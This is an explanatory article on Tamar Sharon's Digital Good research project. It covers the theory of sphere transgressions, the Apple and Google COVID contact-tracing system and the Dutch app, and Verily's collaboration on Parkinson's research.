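# The Digital Good project: Tamar Sharon's research on Big Tech's expansion into health and other public sectors

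## The research plan and the theory behind it, 2018 to 2021

Digital Good was a research project at Radboud University in Nijmegen, the Netherlands, about what happens to medicine and society when companies such as Google and Apple move into health research. The philosopher Tamar Sharon led it, with funding from the European Union's European Research Council (ERC). The project began with a question about the governance of health data and ended with a general theory of "sphere transgressions", which explains why it can be unjust for a company to turn digital expertise into power over medicine, schools or politics, even if it obeys privacy law. Most of the ideas behind the theory were in place by March 2021 and come from two older books, one by an American political philosopher and one by two French sociologists.

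### The grant

Sharon studied history and political theory and received a doctorate in interdisciplinary studies in 2011. She specialises in the philosophy and ethics of technology. She is a professor at Radboud University and co-director of iHub, its centre for research on digitalization and society. She also belongs to the ethics group that advises the President of the European Commission, according to the university's *Prof. T. Sharon (Tamar)*.

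An ERC Starting Grant from the 2018 call, agreement number 804985, funded the project. iHub's *Digital good* (2024) gives the term as 2019 to 2023. Opendata, web and dolomites' *Digital Good*, a copy of the EU's open data, lists the exact dates as 1 January 2019 to 31 December 2023 and the budget as €1,323,473, all of it from the EU. The work continued for about six months longer, since the last reporting period in CORDIS's *The Digital Disruption of Health Research and the Common Good*, an entry in the EU's public database of the research it funds, ends on 30 June 2024.

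### The Googlization of health

Sharon called the trend she wanted to study the "Googlization of health", after Siva Vaidhyanathan's book *The Googlization of Everything* (2011). The term also covers Apple, Amazon, Microsoft and others. In *Health disrupted*, a public lecture for the Dutch Centre for Ethics and Health, Sharon (2020) traced the trend to a change in what counts as health data. Once researchers could link different kinds of datasets, almost anything about a person, from shopping to sleep, might help to predict illness. Medicine then began to look like a problem of collecting and managing data, and most of the companies best at that had previously shown little interest in medicine.

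Her examples vary widely. Project Baseline, which Alphabet's life-science company Verily ran with Duke and Stanford universities, set out to build a reference dataset of human health from some 10,000 healthy volunteers. It collected blood samples and genetic data, as many medical studies do, but also tears, step counts, tweets and insurance claims. 23andMe, a genetic testing company backed by Google, began selling DNA profiles in 2007 and soon started research on the data its customers agreed to share. In Britain, three National Health Service hospitals gave DeepMind, Google's AI company, access to the medical data of about 1.6 million patients without their explicit consent.

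Sharon's plan, in CORDIS's *Digital health research and collective welfare*, rests on the claim that collective welfare is a more pressing question than privacy, the obvious worry in cases like DeepMind's, and that rules giving individuals more control over their data are ill-suited to addressing it. For example, even if every 23andMe customer had read and understood the consent form, and no record ever leaked, the company would still own one of the largest databases of human DNA in the world and could still charge other researchers for access. Individual consent can't settle whether this arrangement is good for everyone else.

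The choice of research questions raises the same difficulty. Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, has cited the hereditary Parkinson's disease in his family as a reason for Google's investment in Parkinson's research. This investment doesn't wrong patients in Parkinson's studies, but people with other diseases may lose out. Kraaijeveld and Sharon (2025) were still making this point after the grant had ended. In *The Increasing Influence of Big Tech in Health and Medicine*, they argue that ethics review boards look mainly for harm to individual patients, while many of the risks here fall on whole populations.

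The plan had four steps. The team would first do fieldwork in Europe and the United States to map the ideas of the common good, or "moral repertoires", that motivate people in several collaborations between technology companies and public research institutions. They would evaluate those ideas and the trade-offs each involves in practice. They would then test two existing proposals for governing health data: commons-based governance, in which the people who contribute data manage them as a shared resource, and solidarity-based governance, which starts from people's willingness to take on burdens for one another. Sharon thought both promising, because they strengthen collective control, but too narrow, because each allows only one idea of the common good. Finally, the team would develop a framework for governing personal health data, for use by research ethicists and policymakers.

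The second step, evaluating competing ideas of the common good, is the hard one because it requires a standard that doesn't simply belong to one of them. The published summary of the plan doesn't include one, and much of Sharon's theoretical work up to 2021 went into finding it.

### Orders of worth

For the mapping, Sharon used *On Justification* by the sociologists Luc Boltanski and Laurent Thévenot. The book examines how people in a dispute justify themselves when they cannot, or will not, use force. They appeal to something that others will recognise as good for everyone. Boltanski and Thévenot found that these appeals fall into a few families, which they named "orders of worth". Each is a shared vocabulary of justification with one highest principle, which people use to rank what is valuable above what is not. In the industrial order, the professional and the functional rank high and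 chaos ranks low. In the civic order, solidarity, equality and participation rank high.

The original list had six orders: the industrial, the civic, the market (wealth and utility), the domestic (family ties and tradition), the inspired (creativity) and fame (public recognition). Later work added a green order, for ecology, and a project order, in which innovation and experiment count for more than stagnation and prudence. The list stays short because a justification works only if the audience already shares its terms, so nobody can expect to persuade others with a private order of worth. Orders can still emerge and disappear as societies change.

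In justification analysis, the method that follows from this, the researcher collects statements that defend an action, identifies what each presents as good for everyone, and assigns it to an order. Sharon (2018), in *When digital health meets digital capitalism*, did this with promotional material from technology companies' health research initiatives and with preliminary interviews with participants. She found five orders: civic, market, industrial, project, and "vitalist", which she added herself and whose highest principle is health or the proliferation of life. Critics of the companies had mostly set private gain against public good, which in her view left room for only one common good, the civic one. The paper appeared in December 2018, a month before the grant began, and is better read as a pilot than as a result. Promotional material is good evidence of which justifications are in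 use, but poor evidence of which ones affect a hospital's decision to sign a contract.

Statements that Sharon quotes in later work show how the sorting works and where it becomes uncertain. In January 2019 Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, told the broadcaster CNBC that Apple's greatest contribution to mankind would be in health. In the passage that Axios' *Health is Apple's next really big thing* (2019) reproduced, he said "We are democratizing it" and spoke of "empowering the individual" with what institutions had held until then. Sharon's *From hostile worlds to multiple spheres* (2021) takes "it" to mean data and classes the statement as civic. She recognises that a sceptic might see only consumer freedom in it, and she answers with the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between "exit", the market freedom to go elsewhere, and "voice", the political freedom to have a say. She thinks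 Cook is appealing to voice. That is debatable, because someone who reads her own heart data on a watch has gained no say in how a hospital is run. Sharon's other Apple example fits better. Sumbul Desai, the company's vice president of health, said that the watch's heart monitor gives people a different way to engage with their physicians.

Jessica Mega, Verily's chief medical officer, is easier to classify. In Business Insider's *We talked to the top scientist at Alphabet's life-sciences company*, she placed the company's value in "the infrastructure you need to handle this next wave of data". Her reasoning fits almost entirely within the industrial order, since she treats the volume of data as the problem and assigns worth to whoever can manage it.

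The example of the project order comes from a physician, Susan Schayes, who wrote in *Why Amazon's hiring of a doctor for senior Americans is noteworthy* (MedCity News, 2018) that health care, above all for older people, is "ripe for disruption". Her article also draws on other orders. She wants doctors to spend more time with each patient, which is close to the domestic value of care, and she thinks none of this is possible unless doctors have a financial stake in their patients' health, which is a market argument. Because such combinations are common, the analysis has to sort individual statements into orders, rather than people or companies.

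### Walzer's spheres

The framework does not settle whether Apple or Verily should have a large role in medicine, and Boltanski and Thévenot would not have wanted it to. They objected to sociologists who explain away people's sense of justice as power or ideology, so they treated every order, including the market, as a real conception of the common good and ranked none above another. Sharon calls this the framework's "normative deficit". It was a particular problem for her because she called for governance with strong civic components in her 2018 paper, and a theory that treats all orders as equal gives no reason to prefer the civic one.

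Sharon took her standard from Michael Walzer's *Spheres of Justice* (1983). Knoll (2019), in *Michael Walzer's Republican Theory of Distributive Justice*, presents the book as a reply to John Rawls, who held that two principles of justice are enough to regulate the distribution of all the basic social goods. Walzer thought the goods were too varied for that, and that education, medical care, money, recognition and political power each belong to a separate sphere with its own fair rule of distribution. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books explained that Walzer finds these rules in a society's own conventions, which give each good its "social meaning". If a society understands medicine as something for the sick, for example, medicine should be distributed according to need rather than wealth.

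Walzer uses an election as an example. Two citizens stand for office and one wins. They are now unequal in politics, which Walzer accepts. He objects if the winner's office also gets her better medical care, or places at better schools for her children. On this view, a just society can contain many inequalities, as long as an advantage in one sphere does not carry over into another. Walzer calls this condition "complex equality".

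A good is "dominant" when the people who have it can turn it into many other goods. Money is the familiar example, since it can buy schooling, treatment and political influence. In a passage that Knoll quotes, Walzer notes that the dominant good in other times and places has been noble birth, land, divine grace or state power. He calls it "tyranny" when people use an advantage from one sphere to gain power in others where it should not count. Tyranny is at its worst when the same people have the advantage in every sphere. A good can also lose its meaning when people distribute it by the wrong rule.

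In the 2020 lecture, Sharon applied the theory to the Googlization of health. She argued that the companies earned their advantage in digital technology fairly but are converting it into an advantage in medicine, where it is illegitimate. In her view, this is tyranny even if it improves people's health. Walzer had no sphere for digital goods, and the team later added one.

### From two worlds to many

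*From hostile worlds to multiple spheres* (March 2021) combines the two theories. It criticizes what the sociologist Viviana Zelizer called the "hostile worlds" doctrine, which holds that the market and the rest of social life are separate and should stay so, and that contact between them corrupts whatever is not for sale. A classic example is Richard Titmuss's argument about blood donation, that commerce weakens the habit of giving. Critics of digital capitalism reason similarly when they describe patients who share their data out of generosity and companies that turn the gift into profit.

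Sharon does not think the doctrine is false. Profit plainly plays a part, and this kind of criticism has helped to move the debate beyond privacy towards fairness and democratic control. She objects that the doctrine recognises only two spheres, assigning freedom and utility to the market and all other moral values to the non-market side. But when companies defend their work in health, they rarely talk about freedom or utility, and talk instead about empowering patients, managing data well and solving society's great problems. Sharon's evidence is a set of quotations, with no counts, and she allows that the analysis may be cursory, but the mismatch between the doctrine and what companies say is clear enough.

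Critics who look only at the market's influence will therefore miss the influence of other orders. Sharon's boldest example is the civic order, which most critics of the companies like. In medicine, it has brought patients more respect and more say, but it has also devalued the domestic order, which involves trust and care for vulnerable people as well as paternalism. If sharing data becomes an act of citizenship, it may also become a duty, so that patients who would rather not share have to justify their choice. The vitalist order carries a different risk. If health comes before everything else, it is easy to justify constant monitoring and give up autonomy.

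Sharon considers the industrial order the most dangerous. When people understand medicine as a problem of data management, data experts begin to count as medical experts and gain influence over research agendas and clinical work. She warns of an "industrial tyranny", in which technical expertise brings power in other spheres, as money does in Walzer's standard example. Her most recent case was the contact-tracing system that Apple and Google built during the pandemic.

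Sharon calls the combined method a "normative pragmatics of justice". According to Radboud University's *Digital Good*, it uses justification analysis for description and Walzer's spheres for evaluation. To combine the two, Sharon has to distinguish orders from spheres. A sphere is something like an institution, and an order is a way of arguing that people can use in any institution. A family belongs to one sphere, but its members can run it civically, with a vote each, industrially, like an efficient factory, or domestically, under a patriarch.

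The fit is still imperfect. Walzer's test concerns who has gained power over one good by holding another, but much of what Sharon describes in 2021 is the spread of a vocabulary. Apple and Google's influence over contact tracing was a conversion of advantage in Walzer's sense. A growing expectation that patients share their data may be a bad development, but it is hard to say who has converted what into what. Sharon also asks which transgressions are harmful and which might be beneficial and lead to "ethical innovation". Walzer's ban on conversion does not settle that question, and she offers no rule for the weighing she recommends. The theory applies most clearly to the industrial case, where both the advantage and its holder can be identified.

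### Is the moral language only rhetoric?

An obvious objection is that companies say they want to empower patients because it sounds better than saying they want to sell watches. If the civic and industrial language hides commercial motives, the hostile worlds critics were right and the extra orders explain nothing.

The circumstances of the statements lend some support to the objection. When Cook spoke of democratizing health, Apple had just issued an earnings warning, and Axios wrote that the company "desperately needs its next act". Mega was explaining what Verily would do with a new $1 billion from investors. Her full sentence, in Business Insider, begins "What we're trying to do with things like that investment", and Sharon's quotation leaves out the words about the investment. The omission is small, but the missing words connect Mega's industrial argument to a market one.

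Sharon concedes that companies use moral language as an instrument and that what they say can differ vastly from what they do. She still thinks the objection is too hasty, because public statements convey what a company and its audience regard as possible, and so can shape decisions, particularly about the design of technology. This is plausible, but the paper contains no case in which a stated value changed a product.

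Sharon's better reply is that a map of the justifications helps to predict which decisions are coming and what they put at risk, whether or not the people offering the justifications are sincere. Even if Mega cared only about money, a hospital that accepted her argument would still come to depend on Verily for its data, and Verily would still gain influence over the hospital's research. Insincere arguments have to appeal to something the audience believes, so even a cynical press release is evidence of what the public will accept. A defender of the hostile worlds view can agree with all of this and add that profit drives the process. Sharon's reply does not refute that claim, but it shows that a critic who looks only at the profit motive will not understand why hospitals and governments let the companies in.

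Sharon also argues that people outside the companies use the same language, which suggests that it is more than corporate spin. Her evidence for this is weak. One example is the study protocol of the Personalized Parkinson Project, in which Verily was a partner. Another is a Duke University scientist's praise for Apple's ResearchKit software, which Sharon quotes from Apple's own website. The third is Schayes, the physician who welcomed disruption. According to the biography under her MedCity News article, Schayes was national director of primary care at ChenMed, a privately held company that sells the kind of care she recommends. She did not work for Amazon and may have believed every word, but her job makes her a poor example of a non-corporate voice.

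## Contact tracing in the pandemic: the first case of sphere transgression

On 10 April 2020, Apple and Google announced that they would jointly develop a system for tracing the contacts of people with COVID-19. Their software runs almost every smartphone in the world, so governments planning their own apps soon had to decide whether to build them on this system. Sharon had firmer evidence in this case than in the companies' moral language, because there was a record of what they allowed governments to do and what they refused.

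### How the system worked

Contact tracing is much older than smartphones. A health worker interviews an infected person, works out whom that person may have infected, and warns them. In spring 2020, there were too few tracers for the number of infections. In principle, an app could work faster and find contacts whom the infected person had forgotten or never known.

Apple and Google first offered an application programming interface (API), a set of functions that health authorities could use to build their own apps, and planned to add tracing to the phones' operating systems later. Sharon describes the design in *Blind-sided by privacy?* (2020). Each phone sends out a random number over low-energy Bluetooth, a short-range radio signal, and changes the number every 10 to 20 minutes. Nearby phones store the numbers they receive. If a user tests positive and consents, her phone shares the numbers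 it has been sending, and other phones check their logs for those numbers and warn their owners if there is a match. The system does not use location data, and the matching happens on the phones rather than on a central server.

Singapore and Australia had chosen a centralised design, in which phones send their contact data to a database run by a health agency or other authority, which works out whom to warn. Privacy experts feared that governments would find other uses for such a database and keep it after the pandemic, as they had kept the surveillance powers they gained after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A group of European academics had therefore written a decentralised protocol, DP-3T, and the companies adopted most of its features. Marcel Salathé, one of its designers, called the choice a "no-brainer", and the European Data Protection Supervisor, an EU privacy authority, tweeted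 that the system seemed to "tick the right boxes". Among the dissenters, Jaap-Henk Hoepman warned that building tracing into the operating system would give the companies a dormant capacity for mass surveillance.

France objected for a different reason. It was building a centralised app, and there were medical arguments for one. Bluetooth passes through walls, so a phone can record a "contact" between neighbours who never met. A central authority can check the data before it sends warnings, which matters because people stop responding after too many false alarms. When French officials looked for a workaround, Apple and Google said they would work only with decentralised technology. France went ahead alone, and the press portrayed it as caring less about privacy than the two companies did. Latvia adopted the system, but one of its representatives described the talks as running into "a Silicon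 Valley-built brick wall" and questioned whether the companies should tell an elected government what it may put in an app.

The companies could insist because they controlled the phones' operating systems. *It Takes Two to Techno-Tango* (Lanzing, Lievevrouw and Siffels, 2022) explains that Apple restricts apps' use of Bluetooth in the background unless they run on the joint system. An app that stops detecting nearby phones when its owner puts the phone in a pocket is not much use for contact tracing. The companies also allowed each country only one app on their system.

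### The argument of "Blind-sided by privacy?"

Sharon published her paper in July 2020, when most of the apps were new or unfinished. She applies Walzer's rule against conversion to the tracing system. Apple and Google have a fair advantage in making digital tools, but because nearly every sector now wants such tools, that advantage also gives them a way into sectors where they have no comparable claim. Authority should come from epidemiological expertise in public health and from democratic accountability in politics. Apple and Google had neither, yet they set the terms on which health authorities could use tracing apps. Sharon concludes that they committed two transgressions, one into health and one into politics, regardless of how well they protected privacy.

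In health, Sharon sees a risk that technical expertise will crowd out medical expertise. A human tracer judges which meetings matter by asking where people were, what they were doing and for how long. Some phones can pick up a signal from 30 metres away but cannot tell whether it came from one metre or 29. Tracers also have to win people's trust, persuade them to stay at home, and find out whether they have food and someone to look after the children, none of which a notification does.

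In politics, Sharon warns of dependence on companies for essential public services and of unelected people making public policy. Governments often invited the companies in. The White House asked Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Amazon to task force meetings in March 2020, and New York's governor chose Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, to chair a commission on technology after the pandemic. Schmidt had recently urged Americans to "be a little more grateful" to technology companies. Sharon replies that gratitude suits charity but not a social contract, because donors can stop giving at any time and citizens have no say in what donors give. This is a good argument about the companies' donations, but it has little to do with the tracing system, where the problem was the conditions the companies imposed.

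The last risk Sharon describes is that the same few companies could accumulate decision-making power across health, education and government. The result would be what Walzer calls tyranny, even if each step looked reasonable.

The paper's most original suggestion is that privacy-friendly design may make sphere transgressions easier. Public debate had treated privacy as the main ethical problem with tracing apps, so a system that solved it seemed to raise few other concerns. The project later counted this among its main findings. According to iHub's summary, companies that comply with privacy law are "at liberty to expand" in health. Sharon does not want less privacy, and she doubts that complete separation of the spheres is possible or desirable. She proposes using law, professional practice and oversight to set preconditions for entering a sphere, but she does not specify those preconditions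 in the paper.

### What the apps achieved

Sharon wrote before anyone had good data on whether the apps worked. The best evidence comes from England and Wales, where the National Health Service (NHS) launched an app built on the Apple and Google system on 24 September 2020. *The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 App* (Wymant, Ferretti and colleagues, 2021) covers its first three months. About 16.5 million people, 28% of the population, used the app regularly, and it sent about 1.7 million warnings.

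They estimated the number of infections the app prevented in two ways. The first was a model that combined the number of warnings, the chance that a warned person was infected, the timing of the warning and how well people kept to quarantine. It produced an estimate of 284,000, with a range of 108,000 to 450,000. The second compared neighbouring local areas with similar case numbers before the launch but different levels of app use. It produced an estimate of 594,000, with a range of 317,000 to 914,000. About 1.9 million cases occurred in the period.

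Neither method is an experiment. The first depends on a guess about quarantine, for which surveys gave widely different figures. The second would be inflated if people who installed the app were also more careful in other ways. An unplanned test came at the end of October 2020, when the NHS changed the app's settings and the number of warnings per infected user rose 2.9 times. *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales* (Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues, 2023) found that the app's estimated effect rose by a similar factor, 2.4 to 2.8. It estimates that the app averted about 1 million cases and 9,600 deaths in its first year. Several of the researchers behind both studies had also published the 2020 modelling that made the case for such apps, and one worked for the agency responsible for this one, so they had a stake in the result. Even so, it seems unlikely that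 the app had no effect.

These results weaken Sharon's doubts about Bluetooth. About 6% of the people the app warned later reported a positive test, close to the 6.9% for close contacts found by human tracers. The app's crude measure of contact therefore predicted infection nearly as well as human tracing did. The app also did not replace human tracing. Wymant and colleagues describe the two as complementary, because the app reached more people outside the infected person's household.

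The results do not affect Sharon's political argument, since on Walzer's view a transgression can do good and still be unjust. They also do not show that the companies picked the better design, because nobody knows what a working centralised app would have achieved in Britain. There is a hint from Norway, which first chose a centralised app. Using contact data from its rollout in spring 2020, Elmokashfi, Sundnes and colleagues (2021), in *Nationwide rollout reveals efficacy of epidemic control through digital contact tracing*, measured a technical tracing efficacy of 80% and estimated that at least 11% of the close contacts the app found were ones human tracers could not have identified. Kendall and colleagues had to work with anonymised, aggregated and minimal data, which they name as a limit of their study, so epidemiologists who wanted a central database did stand to lose useful detail.

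### Who could say no

Britain first tried to build a centralised app. In the account of the London policy institute Chatham House, the NHS's technology unit began work in early March 2020 and consulted the national cybersecurity centre and the privacy regulator. Soon after the launch, reports appeared that the app was failing to detect locked iPhones. Apple would not lift its restriction on background Bluetooth, and Britain switched to Apple and Google's system after spending about £11.8 million. Matt Hancock, the health secretary, accused Apple of being "intransigent".

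Chatham House attributes the failure to a policy that two unelected companies imposed on an elected government, but its account also shows that the government damaged its own case. Leaked advice to ministers suggested that they could gain the ability to identify people in the supposedly anonymous data. The government admitted releasing the app without the impact assessment that data protection law required. When it turned to human tracing in June, it bypassed the local public health teams, which had already lost staff to a decade of cuts, and hired the contractors Sitel and Serco. If epidemiological expertise was crowded out in England, the cause was this decision rather than the API.

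The government's mistakes made its app harder to trust, but the app failed to detect locked iPhones because the companies refused to allow background access, so Sharon's account of the second transgression holds on that point. The companies had a serious reason for refusing. An exception for Britain would have made it harder for Apple to turn down governments that wanted to use the same access to track their populations. But this reasoning leaves two companies to decide how far each government can be trusted.

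A second dispute, a year later, supports her more clearly because it arose inside the companies' own system. Meyer (2021), in *Apple and Google flex privacy muscles with blockage of English COVID contact-tracing*, reported that the companies were blocking an update to the app for England and Wales. The update would have encouraged infected users to upload a list of the venues they had visited, so that the NHS could advise other visitors to get tested. According to ITPro's *Apple and Google block NHS COVID-19 app update*, the plan broke a rule against sharing "location data from the user's device with the public health authority". The reports trace back to the BBC, and the health department said only that the feature was delayed. The NHS had agreed to the rule when it adopted the system, but it still needed two companies' permission to ask infected people for information relevant to an outbreak.

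### Partners in a dance

Some public bodies wanted what Apple and Google offered, which is missing from the picture of companies overruling states. Lanzing and colleagues, two of whom worked outside Sharon's department, traced the European side through policy documents and news reports. On 8 April 2020, two days before Apple and Google's announcement, the European Commission called for a common European approach to tracing apps that respected privacy law. On 17 April, it advised against using location data and judged that decentralised storage best fit the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Two days later, some 300 scientists published a statement that favoured decentralised apps and applauded the companies' initiative. Sharon notes that the European Parliament also called for decentralised apps.

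Lanzing and colleagues call this relationship a "techno-tango", in which the EU and the companies take turns to lead. On their reading, EU rules may have pushed the companies towards a privacy-preserving design, which then narrowed member states' choices. They tentatively suggest that the EU moved from regulating Big Tech towards collaborating with it. The Commission's documents probably had limited influence on the design, because the companies announced it only two days after the first document and a week before the detailed guidance. The GDPR, in force since 2018, and the DP-3T protocol are likelier influences.

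The paper corrects Sharon's account in one respect. The companies overrode the French government but gave the Commission and the Parliament much of what they had asked for. The paper also raises the question of why European institutions judged the system by its compliance with the GDPR rather than by whether governments would keep control of their own health policy, which Sharon's theory needs to address.

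Approval on privacy grounds and the companies' control of the phones both pushed governments towards Apple and Google's API, so the evidence does not clearly show how much privacy eased the companies' expansion. Chatham House reports that Germany, Italy, Denmark and Singapore gave up centralised designs after Apple refused to give way. For those countries, the technical barrier might have been enough on its own. Privacy did make the companies' position respectable and made governments that resisted look like the threat, as France found, but that is a smaller effect than getting the companies into public health in the first place.

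### What the Dutch were arguing about

Lotje Siffels, a doctoral researcher on the project, applied justification analysis to the Dutch public debate about the contact-tracing app. In *Beyond privacy vs. health*, Siffels (2020) argued that people appealed to at least six ideas of the common good. The health minister defended the app as a way to prevent new outbreaks (vitality), but officials also presented it as a way to reopen the economy (market) and make tracing more efficient (industrial). Others saw it as a way to keep up with the twenty-first century (project).

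Privacy usually meant a civil right, which belongs to the civic order. But one speaker Siffels quotes wanted privacy because "that is how we do things here", which makes it a national tradition and part of the domestic order. The distinction matters in practice because a right protects people whose customs differ from the majority's, while a tradition may not. The paper is a short research statement with illustrative quotations and no counts.

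A much larger study, in which Siffels and Sharon took part, reached a similar conclusion. *Normative positions towards COVID-19 contact-tracing apps* (Lucivero, Marelli and colleagues, 2021) drew on 349 interviews in nine European countries and found five positions: opposition, scepticism about feasibility, pondered deliberation, resignation and support. People did not reach these positions simply by choosing between privacy and health.

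Siffels had also noticed that proponents of the Dutch app often shifted from arguing that it would automate the work of the municipal health services to arguing that it would improve on that work. A full case study of this shift followed four years later.

### Technosolutionism and the CoronaMelder

*Where Technology Leads, the Problems Follow* (Siffels and Sharon, 2024) examines why the Dutch government wanted an app at all. Technosolutionism usually means the belief that complex social problems have simple technological solutions. Siffels and Sharon use the critic Evgeny Morozov's stricter definition, in which the solution comes first and people then redefine the problem to suit it. Sleep, for example, becomes a problem to optimise once someone sells sensors that can monitor it. Since all policy problems are partly a matter of definition, Siffels and Sharon object to redefinition only when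 it happens without careful deliberation.

They read policy documents from April to December 2020, including expert advice, parliamentary debates and the health minister's letters, and looked for statements of the app's purpose. They also followed a Slack channel where developers, civil servants and critics discussed the app, and spoke to people involved.

In early April the app's purpose was clear. The minister, Hugo de Jonge, wanted it to support the municipal health services, which had too few contact tracers. On 18 and 19 April the ministry held an "appathon", a public test of prototypes, where officials began to stress that an app could also warn people faster and find contacts whom the infected person did not know, such as a fellow diner in a restaurant. By May the ministry was describing the app as an addition to human tracing that must not disrupt it. The choice of Apple and Google's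 API had further limited what the app could do, because with decentralised storage it could neither show where the virus was spreading nor pass personal data to human tracers. When the app came out in October as the CoronaMelder, its stated purpose was to trace contacts better and faster.

The minister also changed his measure of success. In April he aimed for 60% of the population to use the app, but in September he declined to name a number. By November 22.5% had downloaded it, and he reported instead that, among people who had already received a warning from the app when they booked a test, 99.8% had not yet heard from a human tracer. That figure suggests the app warned people quickly, but it does not measure how many of them were infected or how many infections the warnings prevented.

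Siffels and Sharon identify three harms. The process bypassed democratic deliberation because the government settled on an app before comparing alternatives. It brought Apple and Google into public health policy, since a government set on having an app depends on the companies that control the phones. It also created an "orphan problem", in which the shortage of tracers remained while the CoronaMelder cost €23 million and received most of the attention. Budget cuts, which no app could reverse, had helped cause the shortage. A second app that did help the tracers appeared about nine months after the first, with little publicity.

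The orphan problem is the most convincing of the three. The shift in purpose was perhaps less complete than they say. *The Dutch COVID-19 Notification App*, an evaluation among users and contact tracers, still lists relieving the health services first among the app's aims. The new purpose was also sensible. Wymant and colleagues found that the British app had advantages in speed and in contacts with strangers, and it would have been foolish to ignore these because nobody had mentioned them in April. The ministry went wrong by never openly saying that its original plan had failed or asking whether the new one was worth the money.

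The paper ends with a criticism of design ethics, the practice of building values such as privacy into a technology during its development. By that standard the CoronaMelder was a success. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, called the privacy safeguards "a huge win" in an assessment published by the European network EDRi, but added that the health authority's problems with testing and tracing remained. The panel of ethicists that advised the ministry on the design asked when a contact-tracing app is effective, but not whether an app was the right solution. Siffels and Sharon think this weakness is inherent in design ethics, because ethicists usually arrive after someone has decided to build something, and their good advice on how to build it makes that decision look better than it was. They want ethical reflection to begin while a government can still choose not to use technology.

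Earlier advice may not be enough to change a government's plans. On 13 April 2020, before the appathon, 61 scholars and other experts advised the government in a letter to keep open the option of having no app. On 28 April the government's own advisory council (WRR, 2020) warned of "techno-solutionism" in a paper for a parliamentary hearing on the app. Both the experts and the council raised the question of whether to have an app at all, which the ethics panel later left out, but the ministry went on building it.

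## Medical research with Verily and Apple: what the case studies found

Governments that wanted a working contact-tracing app had little choice but to accept Apple and Google's terms. Medical researchers usually have more choice, since they can study Parkinson's disease without Verily and run clinical studies without iPhones. When they do work with these companies, it is less obvious that the companies have taken anything from medicine, because people with medical expertise invited them and expect to benefit.

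### The Personalized Parkinson Project

Parkinson's disease progresses quickly in some people and slowly in others, and doctors cannot reliably predict which. Radboud University's medical centre in Nijmegen is working with Verily to find biomarkers, measurable signs of the disease that would help predict its course. *The Personalized Parkinson Project* (Bloem, Marks and colleagues, 2019) describes a plan to recruit 650 adults diagnosed within the previous five years and follow each of them for two years. The entry criteria were deliberately broad, and other illnesses ruled a patient out only if they were severe enough to obscure the symptoms of Parkinson's.

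Participants come to Nijmegen three times, a year apart, for a full day of tests. They arrive at least 12 hours after their last dose of medication, so that staff can test their movement before and after the next one. Staff also test memory and reasoning, take blood and stool samples, record heart activity and, at the first and last visits, scan the brain. The only optional test is a spinal fluid sample. The researchers also request a copy of each participant's medical record from their family doctor.

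Between visits, participants wear the Verily Study Watch, a research device that records movement, pulse, the heart's electrical activity and skin conductance, along with the temperature, humidity, air pressure and light around the wearer. It shows the wearer very little. Bloem and colleagues had calculated that they needed 565 participants for a 90% chance of detecting weak associations. According to *Daily‐Life, Sensor‐Derived Tremor Measures Are Sensitive to Progression in Early Parkinson's Disease*, the cohort ended up with 520, who wore the watch for a median of 22 hours a day. Verily's main contribution is this near-continuous observation, which no clinic could provide.

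The medical centre examines the participants and stores their samples. ParkinsonNet, a Dutch network of 3,200 specialised professionals, and a patients' association with more than 8,000 members help recruit them. Verily supplies the watch, processes its data, analyses some of the samples in its own laboratories and contributes its skill in data analysis. Verily employees also co-wrote the protocol, so the company presumably helped design the study too.

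The hospital Sharon's team was studying belongs to the team's own university complex. Bart Jacobs, a Radboud computer scientist who co-wrote the protocol, also wrote a paper on contact-tracing apps with Sharon and others, which CORDIS lists among the project's publications. This closeness may have made the study easier to observe, but it also meant the team was judging its colleagues' work.

### Who controls the data

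The watch sends encrypted data to Verily's cloud. Verily processes the data and uploads them to a shared system called PEP, short for polymorphic encryption and pseudonymization. Verily knows which device produced the data but not who wore it. PEP encrypts data without deciding in advance who will hold the key, and it gives each research group a different pseudonym for the same participant. A group can decrypt only the part of the dataset it has permission to use, and groups cannot readily combine their parts to learn more about one person.

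Outside researchers from any country can apply for access. A review committee judges the relevance and scientific quality of their proposals. Researchers must also sign a contract that forbids them to identify participants or commercialise the raw data. Any new use beyond what participants agreed to needs fresh consent and ethical approval.

This arrangement partly addresses a worry Sharon raised in openDemocracy's *Beyond privacy* (2022), that technology companies might become gatekeepers of the datasets they help to compile. A committee decides who gets access, so access depends heavily on who sits on it. The ban on commercial use covers raw data, but the study's most valuable product may turn out to be something else, such as an algorithm that converts wrist movements into a measure of disease.

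CORDIS lists "non-equitable returns" among the risks that privacy law misses in the project's view. The term refers to a company exploiting public data without fair compensation. The large Dutch contribution to the Parkinson study includes a hospital, a national network of professionals and several hundred patients who take part for two years. Whether the public gets a fair return depends on who may sell what comes out of the study and at what price, which encryption does not affect.

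### What participants get back

*The participatory turn in health and medicine* (Siffels, Sharon and Hoffman, 2021) examines the position of participants in data-intensive medical research. It discusses the rise of the civic order in this research and the felt need to "give back" to the people who supply the data. iHub lists the paper as an application of the project's method.

The Parkinson protocol contains several arrangements of this kind. A panel of 20 patients advises the researchers and, before the study began, commented on its procedures, recruitment materials and ways of keeping participants enrolled. Each participant has the same personal assessor throughout and can call a helpdesk. The study also has newsletters and events, and participants choose which topics its website covers.

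Bloem and colleagues describe the assessor, the helpdesk and the newsletters as "retention strategies", meant to stop people from dropping out. In the terms of justification analysis, a newsletter can be both civic, as something owed to a partner in research, and industrial, as a way to protect the dataset. The personal assessor also brings in the trust and care of the domestic order. These aims need not conflict, and participants may not mind which of them is the reason for the newsletter. They would conflict if, for example, participants wanted to see their own watch data and the researchers feared that this would change their behaviour, and a protocol cannot show whose wishes would prevail.

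The patients' influence is also limited, because they advise on how the study treats them but the review committee decides who may use their data. In Hirschman's terms, a seat on an advisory panel gives them some "voice", but much less than a vote would.

### The watch as a measure of disease

One of the project's case studies concerned Verily and Apple's work on a "digital biomarker" for Parkinson's, a measure of the disease based on sensor data. CORDIS lists no paper devoted to this case study. Sharon published only a short argument about it, in the openDemocracy essay. She writes that Verily can succeed without sharing anyone's data with third parties. If its biomarker is accurate, it may become integral to Parkinson's research, which would make Verily hard to do without.

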